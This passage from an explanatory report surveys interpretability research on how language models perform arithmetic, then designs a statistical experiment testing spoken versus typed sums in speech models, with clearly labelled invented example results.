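| Possible answer | Between 40 and 49 | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 43 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the three patterns also fits other numbers, but only 43 fits all three. A real model combines many more neurons, which contribute unequally.

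The researchers tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Many answers were still right, presumably because the neurons for the remaining patterns were still active.

On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the problems it got right, but their combined boost to the right answer was slightly weaker. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few neurons matched the problem. Some neurons also fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern. A neuron for even numbers, for example, might respond to most of them but not to 226.

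### Adding by rotation

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition, a model represents each whole number by its overall size and its position on several dials. On a dial with ten positions, 6, 16 and 26 have the same position. The full representation of a number *a* has nine values, which are *a* itself and both cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for each of four dials, with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions.

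To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each dial. For 26 + 17, that gives the following.

| Positions on the dial | Angle for 26 | Angle for 17 | Combined angle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | Remainder 3 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° (468° − 360°) | Last digit 3 |
| 100 | 93.6° | 61.2° | 154.8° | 43 |

The 100-position dial would be enough if it were perfectly precise, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give 42 or 44 instead of 43. The other dials have wider gaps between positions and can correct such errors. The value for overall size distinguishes 43 from 143, which has the same position on every dial.

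Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching: they replaced GPT-J's representation of the first number with a reconstruction from the nine values and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original representation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of values. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

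The researchers could not isolate the calculation in the model that would produce the rotation, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. They used only sums of numbers up to 99. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate of the three, at 98%. They suggest that rotation may be one of several methods that models use.

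Periodic representations alone are weak evidence of calculation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every system they examined, including simple word vectors and even a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal repeating every ten numbers than a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on the same text, but a simple classifier could read the last digit only from the transformer's number vectors. The patching results are therefore much better support for the rotation account than the periodic representations are.

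The rotation and heuristics accounts may describe the same process. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related versions of Llama. A neuron that responds to results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 could be getting its input from the five-position dial. The dials would also explain how a neuron can respond to the remainder of a sum when the question contains only the two operands, which the heuristics account leaves open.

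### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons that each control one digit of the answer. They looked for neurons whose activations depended on the pair of digits in a single column. When they gave models 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, and replaced the activations of the group controlling the units digit with those from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773, the answer became 573.

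In Llama 3 8B, an intervention like this changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions when it targeted the units digit, 33% when it targeted the tens and 68.5% when it targeted the hundreds. Across three models and two operations, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 68.5%. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups.

The sums used to find these groups had no carries. Only about 30% of sums of two random three-digit numbers have no carry out of the units or tens. To test a sum with a carry, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activations from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. The units digits of the first sum, 7 and 5, produce a 2 and a carry. The intervention mainly favored 572, which has the new last digit but not the carry, over 582, which has both. They infer that some other part of the model handles carries. These groups therefore don't account for carrying,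 where text models make many of their mistakes.

In a small follow-up, one neuron in the units group responded to even results and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. These are the kinds of patterns the heuristics rely on, so some of the heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure.

### Whether heuristics count as computing

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. Exact computation doesn't require a particular method, so the lack of a single algorithm doesn't rule it out. The three patterns in the table above pick out 43 for any two numbers that add up to it, even if the model hasn't seen that pair before.

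Each neuron follows a simple rule, but many such neurons together could still compute a sum. An electronic adder is likewise built from parts that each respond to a simple pattern of inputs and cannot add alone. The model also looks unlikely to have memorized a separate answer to each addition problem. There are about 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers with a sum below 1,000, and in the study about 3,200 late-layer neurons were enough to account for most of the model's performance on them.

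However, the parts of an adder fit together to guarantee the right answer, while the model's neurons only make it likely. The model fails when their combined boost to the right answer is too weak. Each neuron's rule may also work only within a particular range. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 16,500 unless the model can reuse it on one group of digits at a time. This could contribute to the failures beyond familiar lengths.

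Such a model seems to compute approximately, within the range where its patterns cover the possible answers. Calling the computation exact would require near-perfect accuracy on number pairs that were not in the training data, and outsiders rarely know what that data contained. Either way, these neurons respond to the numbers rather than to surface cues like the word "more", and their combined output is a specific answer.

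### The same neurons in sums and stories

A model could still use one method for bare arithmetic and another for word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared the neurons that three Llama models used for bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. The models had to give the answer as a single token, with no written steps. These are their percentage accuracies on the same 2,520 multiplications.

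| Model | Bare arithmetic | Word problems | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 96.9 |

The smallest model did more than twice as well on the stories as on the bare products. The same kind of contrast led Wei and colleagues to suspect pattern matching in speech models, but here the model reads text and the numbers are identical in both forms. The form of the question must therefore affect how well the model retrieves or calculates the product. The larger models, however, did better on the bare products.

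Naganna and colleagues found a set of neurons that mattered whether a problem was posed as bare arithmetic, a story or code. Keeping only these neurons in the later layers preserved most of the models' preference for the right answer, while removing them greatly weakened it. They then took problems that a model solved as a story or code but failed as bare arithmetic, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications.

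They conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit and that some forms of a question fail to activate it properly. The overlap between the neurons supports this, but the corrections are weaker evidence than they seem. The copied activations came from layer 16 onward, and a classifier could already read the answer from the model at layer 19 more than half the time, so the copying may have transferred a finished answer. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing, which shows that the shared neurons matter but not whether they were calculating the answer or passing it on.

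In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared how five text models process numerals and number words. The models used similar circuits for "2 \* 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit when the task was only to spell out the same expression. The circuit therefore depended more on whether the model had to calculate than on how the numbers were written.

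### When number words miss the numeral circuit

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) showed in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that using similar circuits doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. They tested 13 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants, from six families and with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The problems had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half required a carry.

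| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

To find the circuits, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron at the end of the question contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. They compared the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the neurons that would have produced the right answer may not be the ones it used. The top 1% of neurons formed the circuit.

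Overlap here is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. A value of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belonged to the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

Across 13 models, those whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Some other difference between the models, such as size, could also raise both overlap and accuracy.

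The results for individual problems don't have this weakness, because they compare problems within each model. De Varda and colleagues added up how much the numeral circuit's neurons contributed to each problem expressed in words. In English, 12 of the 13 models were more likely to answer correctly when they used the circuit more. Models almost always failed when use was low, and still often failed when it was high. The circuit therefore seems close to necessary for these sums, but using it isn't enough to get them right.

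They also checked the estimates by direct patching. They gave each model the version with the signs swapped and replaced the numeral circuit's activations with those from the original problem. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random neurons.

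In balanced samples for Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found from numeral problems that the model got wrong hardly predicted its success on problems in words. Once each sample contained 80% correct answers, a circuit found in any of the four formats predicted success in the other three. The models therefore seem to use a common set of neurons for all four formats, though to different degrees, and numerals seem to differ from the other formats only in that the models solve them more accurately.

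A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicts errors at least as well as circuit use. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness on English problems, and circuit use accounted for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Circuit use still added some information in every language, and unlike uncertainty, it links errors to particular neurons.

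De Varda and colleagues did not test speech, and each of their prompts contained just one worked example. They identified the neurons but not the algorithm those neurons carry out, so a model could use the numeral circuit heavily on a problem even if that circuit relied on rough heuristics. The large drop from numerals to words may not apply to models that write out their steps, since they can first turn the words into numerals. Balter and colleagues found almost no difference between numerals and number words in several larger models.

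Still, the finding suggests a specific reason for Ultravox's trouble with bare sums. Its text model, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of the 13 models. If spoken numbers use the numeral circuit as weakly as written number words do, Ultravox could recognize every digit and still fail at the sum. In that case, its matched cascade would have an advantage whenever Whisper writes the numbers as numerals. Like the idea of an approximate internal transcript, this explanation doesn't by itself account for why Ultravox does so well on stories.

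### Reading errors from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer, and balanced the 800 sums between right and wrong answers.

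One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Another set predicted the first digit of the correct answer almost as well, even though the model was wrong on about half of the sums. When the two predictions differed, the model was probably about to make a mistake. Most error detectors that compared the two predictions, or were trained directly to recognize errors, were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

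The model may therefore hold information about the right answer that it fails to use. But a probe could also read the two operands and add them itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained other probes, which could read the operands' digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, while the correct answer became readable only in much later layers. This makes it less likely that the probe does the whole addition, although later layers might also arrange the operands so that they are easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. A fairly good estimate of the sum would often be enough to get its first digit right.

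Without further training, the probes trained on bare sums were also right about 85% of the time on the written steps of word problems that needed only addition. The model therefore seems to represent the two kinds of calculation in a similar way.

Detecting an error did not usually lead to a correction. Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo 200 steps that the detector had flagged, 178 of which were wrong. The best prompts corrected 21 of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones unchanged. *The Validation Gap* likewise reports that models use largely separate parts to compute sums and to check them, and that they are worse at checking.

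An experimenter could train such probes on typed sums and apply them to spoken ones. If a probe recovered the right answer when the speech model gave a wrong one, the model must have had usable information about the operands. The probe would have to recover more than the first digit of the answer, because that digit can stay the same even if the model mishears 892 as 882.

### From typed sums to spoken ones

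A search found no study that traces the circuit a speech language model uses for arithmetic. The closest is *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), in which Cho, Yoo and colleagues gave two models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, recordings and typed statements that contradicted each other. In one example, the recording and the text disagree about whether a man has been married two or three times, and the model has to choose.

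On such number questions, Qwen2-Audio's answer followed the audio 44% of the time and Ultravox's 18%. After Cho and colleagues disabled the text circuit at the positions of the typed statement, the figures rose to 85% and 95%. So the spoken number was still available inside the models even when it didn't determine their answers.

They also compared the circuits for spoken and typed statements. In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits hardly overlapped at the positions of the statement. In both models, they overlapped heavily where the model processed the question and produced its answer, and swapping them there barely affected performance. Spoken sums may therefore reach the same late neurons as typed sums. But the models only had to pick a number they had heard or read, so this isn't evidence that they could calculate with it.

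Cho and colleagues found that audio activations come to resemble text activations mainly in the deeper layers. In typed arithmetic, Llama 3 8B starts producing the answer about halfway through its layers. If a spoken number becomes usable only after that point, it could be too late to compute the sum, though the model could still repeat the number.

Cho and colleagues' back-patching method could test whether late conversion causes the errors on spoken sums. They copied audio activations from a late layer into an earlier one and ran the rest of the model again. On English number questions, this raised the share of answers that followed the audio by nine percentage points in Qwen2-Audio and four in Ultravox, though the Ultravox gain was within the margin of error. If back-patching corrected the answers to spoken sums without making the numbers any easier for the model to repeat, late conversion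 would be a likely cause of the errors.

Ultravox is a good model for a fuller experiment because researchers have already studied the arithmetic of its text model. The experimenter would first use de Varda and colleagues' method on typed sums to find Ultravox's numeral circuit. The experimenter would then record the same sums in one voice, in pairs that differ only in "plus" and "minus", adding silence to keep the recordings aligned. The set should also include typed number words and spoken stories with the same numbers. Ultravox would have to answer immediately, since otherwise it could write the numbers as numerals before calculating.

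For the sums whose numbers Ultravox can repeat correctly, its use of the numeral circuit would help to separate several explanations.

| Use of the numeral circuit | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wrong | The spoken numbers don't reach the circuit in a usable form |
| High | Wrong | The circuit miscalculates or receives inexact numbers |
| Low | Right | The model has another method, possibly recall |
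| Higher in stories than in bare sums | Better in stories | The surrounding words make the numbers easier to use |

The experimenter should then intervene in a way that can't simply carry over a finished answer. Suppose Ultravox hears "26 plus 17" and, in a separate run, reads "31 + 52". The experimenter copies into the spoken run only the information that attention heads move from the typed 52 to the final position. If the answer changes to 78, the model has added the spoken 26 to the typed 52, because 78 is not the answer to either question. An answer of 83 would suggest that the copied activations already contained the answer to the typed problem, and an answer of 43 would suggest that the model didn't use them.

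## Combining the tests in one experiment

Digit-length splits, matched stories, typed copies and perception checks are more informative when they all use the same numbers. Balter and colleagues came close to this with their multiplication tests. The experiment below adds stories and misleading keywords, and uses addition and subtraction because words like "more" and "fewer" can suggest either operation.

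### Nine versions of each problem

The experimenter draws random pairs of whole numbers with 2, 3, 4 or 6 digits and no zeros. Half of the pairs are for addition and half for subtraction. At each length, half need exactly one carry (or one borrow, in subtraction) and half need none, so the number of carries doesn't increase with length. Each combination of length and carrying has 300 pairs, for a total of 2,400.

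Each pair appears in three framings that have the same answer.

| Framing | Question | Right answer | Answer if the keyword decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What is 64 minus 27? | 37 | No keyword |
| Ordinary story | Bobby scored 64 points. Ann scored 27 fewer than Bobby. How many did Ann score? | 37 | 37 |
| Misleading keyword | Bobby scored 64 points, which was 27 more than Ann scored. How many did Ann score? | 37 | 91 |

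For additions, "more" and "fewer" change places. Points in a game work well because a score can plausibly have two digits or six.

The model receives every question as a recording, as typed numerals and as typed number words. That makes nine versions of each pair and 21,600 answers in total. Each version needs its own conversation, with the same typed instruction. The typed number words should match the recording exactly, including whether the voice says "four hundred and twelve" or "four hundred twelve".

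A perception check on each of the 7,200 recordings brings the total to 28,800 replies. Balter and colleagues collected more answers than that from some models, so a small team can manage this with one open model. Giving the typed versions to the original text model would add 14,400 answers and show which weaknesses existed before the speech training.

Six synthetic voices, the number that Billa used, can each read 50 of the 300 pairs in a group. The same voice should read all three framings of a pair, so that a difference between framings can't come from the voice. Wei and colleagues warn that synthetic speech lacks the variability of human speech, so a smaller set of human recordings would also be useful.

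New numbers and new stories prevent the model from recalling whole problems, though it may still remember many two-digit sums.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how accuracy should change if only one thing is wrong with the model. A dagger marks a change that at least one other explanation also predicts.

| Change in the question | Keyword cues | Remembered answers | Mishearing | Unreliable arithmetic | Trouble with number words |
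|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 digits, in numerals | Same | Drop † | Same | Drop † | Same |
| 2 to 6 digits, in speech | Same | Drop † | Drop † | Drop † | Drop † |
| No carry to one carry | Same | Same | Same | Drop | Same |
| Bare to ordinary story, in speech | Same | Same | Possible rise † | Same | Possible rise † |
| Ordinary story to misleading keyword | Drop | Same | Same | Same | Same |
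| Numerals to number words | Same | Same | Same | Same | Drop |
| Numerals to speech | Same | Same | Drop † | Same | Drop † |

A model that hears well and computes exactly should stay the same in every row.

Four of the five explanations predict lower accuracy on longer spoken numbers, so that result, which Spoken-MQA's split between short and long sums provides, does little to distinguish them. Tests that vary carrying, misleading keywords or typed number words are better because each change should affect accuracy under only one of the explanations.

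Real models may have several faults at once, and some predictions depend on details. For example, a model that has memorized sums only as numerals would also do worse with number words. Wrong answers help distinguish the faults. A keyword error should give the result of the opposite operation, while a mishearing should give the correct result for the numbers the model repeats in the perception check.

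### Why interactions are more informative

An interaction is the amount by which the gap between two conditions changes when another factor changes. Suppose a model's accuracy on two-digit numbers is 98% in numerals and 95% in speech, and its accuracy on six-digit numbers is 88% in numerals and 65% in speech. The gap between numerals and speech grows from 3 points to 23, so the interaction is 20 points.

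Of the four possible causes of the 30-point drop in speech, unreliable arithmetic and remembered answers should lower accuracy in both forms, so neither explains the extra 20 points well. That leaves mishearing and trouble with number words. If accuracy on typed number words also falls to about 65%, mishearing isn't needed to explain the drop. If it falls only to 88%, mishearing is the better explanation.

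An interaction also cancels some experimental errors. If the scoring script wrongly rejects 3% of spoken replies at every length, the measured gap between speech and numerals is too large, but the change in that gap across lengths is still correct.

However, differences in percentage points can mislead when recognition errors and calculation errors combine. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of spoken questions correctly at every length, and calculates correctly 95% of the time with two digits and 60% with six. Its accuracy from speech is then 85.5% with two digits and 54% with six. The gap between calculation accuracy and speech accuracy shrinks from 9.5 points to 6, although recognition is equally accurate at both lengths. The ratio of speech accuracy to calculation accuracy stays at 0.9. An interaction is therefore more convincing if it appears in both the differences and the ratios.

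### How many pairs are enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the similar questions it could have contained. An accuracy of p on n questions then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For Ultravox's 45.4% on 273 bare sums, the standard error is 3.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 6 points) either way, from roughly 39% to 51%.

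That is enough to distinguish Ultravox from its matched cascade, which scored 67.0%. Smaller gaps need more questions. To detect a difference between 80% and 70% in four out of five experiments (a power of 80%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of items per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

This applies to length and carrying, because a two-digit problem and a six-digit problem have to be different items. For framing and input, every condition uses the same pairs of numbers, so the experimenter can compare answers pair by pair. Here are invented results for one cell.

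| | Right from speech | Wrong from speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from numerals | 195 | 45 | 240 |
| Wrong from numerals | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The model scores 80% from numerals and 70% from speech. McNemar's test, used earlier to compare matched sums and stories, checks whether the 60 number pairs that the model got right in only one format split evenly between the two formats. A split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance about once in 7,000 experiments. If we treated the two columns of answers as unrelated samples, the chance of the same 10-point gap would appear to be one in 230. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares the two formats on the same numbers, so differences in difficulty between pairs don't affect the result.

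When only a few pairs disagree, the test should use exact binomial probabilities. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods disagree on 9 of 20 items and one method wins 8 of the 9. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 3.9%.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time as about 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of items and d is the share of them on which the two conditions disagree. This is 8.3 percentage points for 35 disagreements in 200 items, and 7.2 points for the 60 in 300 above.

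At that rate of disagreement, about 150 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point gap. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 300, because it combines two gaps, each with its own noise. Each group therefore has 300 pairs.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as paired tests across 40 comparisons between models. The paper also describes an easy mistake in planning the sample size. Several common calculators give a sample size for unpaired data, and reducing that figure to account for the correlation between the two sets of answers can give only half the number of items needed. In one example, this calculation gave 515 items, but the experiment needed 1,028.

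The nine versions of a pair also aren't independent items. Miller calls such groups clusters and shows that ignoring them can make results look far too precise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the clusters.

Models that choose their words partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise, but in one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. A script can easily generate new pairs, so repeated answers are most useful for the human recordings. Miller advises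 against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, because that can change how the model behaves.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

The design has 72 cells, which allow 2,556 pairwise comparisons. If nothing affected accuracy, about 128 of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free program for such statistics, to reanalyze a published ranking of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons.

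The experimenter should therefore list a few comparisons before the test. The seven rows of the predictions table are a natural choice. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the 5% threshold by seven, which gives about 0.7%.

A single statistical model can then use all the answers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, demonstrate mixed models, which estimate the effect of each factor while allowing some questions to be harder than others. For this experiment, the formula would be

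log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + length + carrying + framing + input + interactions + pair + voice,

where p is the probability of a correct answer. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is what matters here, because a claim that a model can add six-digit numbers covers pairs that the experimenter didn't draw. If the team tests several speech models, it can add the model as another factor, as Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends.

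Most cells in the predictions table contain "same", but a nonsignificant result doesn't establish "same", because the experiment may be too small to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a better test, in which the experimenter first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checks that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose number words and numerals give different outcomes on 30 of 300 pairs, 15 in each direction. The interval runs from −3 to +3 points, so the experimenter can claim the two forms are equivalent to within 5 points, but not to within 2.

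### Mistakes in scoring and filtering

A scoring script can create a speech gap where none exists. If the model answers "37" to typed questions and "thirty-seven" to recordings, a script that recognizes only digits will mark the spoken ones wrong. A script that takes the last number in the reply will extract 27 instead of 37 from "Ann scored 37, since Bobby beat her by 27". The prompt should therefore ask for a final line containing only the answer, in digits. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. That sample should include replies to all three forms of input.

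Using whole numbers avoids the rounding problem in Spoken-MQA. A team that wants decimals should use only addition and subtraction, which have exact decimal answers, and calculate the answer key with decimal arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic turns 0.1 + 0.2 into 0.30000000000000004. Scoring should require exact answers, because a 1% margin on a result of 600,000 would allow an error of 6,000, and a rough estimate would pass.

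The model should have the same opportunity to reason in every cell. The main run should ask for only the answer, so that the model can't first write the spoken numbers as numerals. A second run can let the model write out its steps, with a length limit high enough that replies to recordings aren't cut off more often than replies to typed questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report the reasoning setting with the results and keep full records of the replies.

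Those records may not show whether a commercial service used a calculator or transcribed the recording before the model answered. Experimenters can turn off web search and code execution where the service allows it, but they can be sure only if they run an open model on their own computer.

Very strong and very weak models need different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did much harder multiplications without error, would probably score close to 100% in every cell. That would be good evidence that it can do these calculations, but it wouldn't reveal a weakness that appears only with longer numbers. Xie and colleagues report that Mini-Omni got only 2.3% of Spoken-MQA's long sums right, or about four answers, so a misleading keyword could hardly lower its score. A pilot with about 20 pairs per cell can show which lengths are suitable, as long as those pairs don't appear in the main test.

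The usual formula for the standard error also fails for perfect scores, because it gives zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small samples. For 300 correct answers out of 300, the Wilson interval runs from 98.7% to 100%. If a model gets all 50 pairs that one voice reads in a cell right, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

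The experimenter should not compare only the recordings that pass the perception check with the full set of typed problems. Numbers that are hard for the model to repeat may also be hard to calculate with, so the remaining spoken problems can be easier than the typed ones. The experimenter should first report the results for all recordings, then compare the spoken and typed versions of the problems whose recordings passed.

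### An invented result, step by step

Suppose a team runs the experiment on one open model that answers without writing out steps. Each of these invented results is the percentage of correct answers on 300 pairs.

| Question | Numerals | Number words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, 2 digits, one carry | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Bare, 3 digits, one carry | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| Bare, 4 digits, one carry | 96 | 88 | 84 |
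| Bare, 6 digits, one carry | 90 | 72 | 66 |
| Bare, 6 digits, no carry | 96 | 78 | 72 |
| Ordinary story, 2 digits, one carry | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Misleading keyword, 2 digits, one carry | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| Ordinary story, 6 digits, one carry | 88 | 71 | 68 |
| Misleading keyword, 6 digits, one carry | 77 | 62 | 58 |

The model's 90% accuracy on six-digit problems in numerals can't come from remembered answers, and a rough estimate would hardly ever be exactly right. The model must therefore be calculating, though not perfectly. A carry lowers its accuracy from 96% to 90%, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error of about 4. The comparison is unpaired because the problems with and without a carry are different pairs. A difference this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, which is below the 0.7% threshold.

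The misleading keyword lowers accuracy by 10 to 12 points in speech and 9 to 12 in the typed forms. The model therefore follows the keyword about equally often whether the question is spoken or typed. Suppose that 36 of the 45 wrong answers to questions with two-digit numerals and a misleading keyword are exactly what the opposite operation gives. In those cases, the model chose the operation from a surface cue and then carried it out correctly.

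Speech has a different effect, lowering accuracy on bare problems with one carry by 3 points at two digits and 24 at six, an interaction of 21 points. If 15 of the 300 two-digit pairs and 90 of the six-digit pairs are answered correctly in only one of the two forms, the interaction's margin of error is about 6 points. The ratio of spoken to numeral accuracy also falls, from 97% to 73%, so the interaction appears whether the effect of speech is measured as a difference or a ratio.

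At six digits, typed number words account for 18 of the 24 points lost, with no sound involved. The remaining 6 points are the difference between typed number words and speech. Suppose 42 pairs are right only from number words and 24 only from speech. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is too often to pass the 0.7% threshold.

The perception checks help with those 6 points. Suppose the model correctly repeats the numbers and operation in 240 of the 300 six-digit recordings.

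| Pairs | Numerals | Number words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 270 (90%) | 216 (72%) | 198 (66%) |
| 240 that passed the check | 228 (95%) | 195 (81%) | 192 (80%) |
| 60 that failed the check | 42 (70%) | 21 (35%) | 6 (10%) |

On the 240 pairs whose recordings the model heard correctly, it scores 80% from speech and 81% from typed number words. Comparing that 80% with the 72% for all typed number words would wrongly suggest that the model calculates better from speech, because the misheard pairs were harder even in numerals. Across all pairs, the model gives 18 fewer correct answers from speech than from number words. Fifteen of those 18 are on the misheard pairs, so mishearing is a plausible cause of most of this difference.

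Putting a problem in a story doesn't seem to help the model recognize or use the numbers. Its accuracy from speech is 66% on six-digit bare problems and 68% on ordinary stories, a difference too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

The team could reasonably conclude that this model computes most additions and subtractions of up to six digits when they are written as numerals, that a misleading keyword makes it choose the wrong operation in roughly one story in nine, and that its extra errors on long spoken numbers come mainly with the change from numerals to words. This conclusion applies only to synthetic voices, answers without written steps and calculations with at most one carry. The results also don't show whether the model fails on spoken and typed number words for the same internal reason, since two different faults could lower accuracy by similar amounts.
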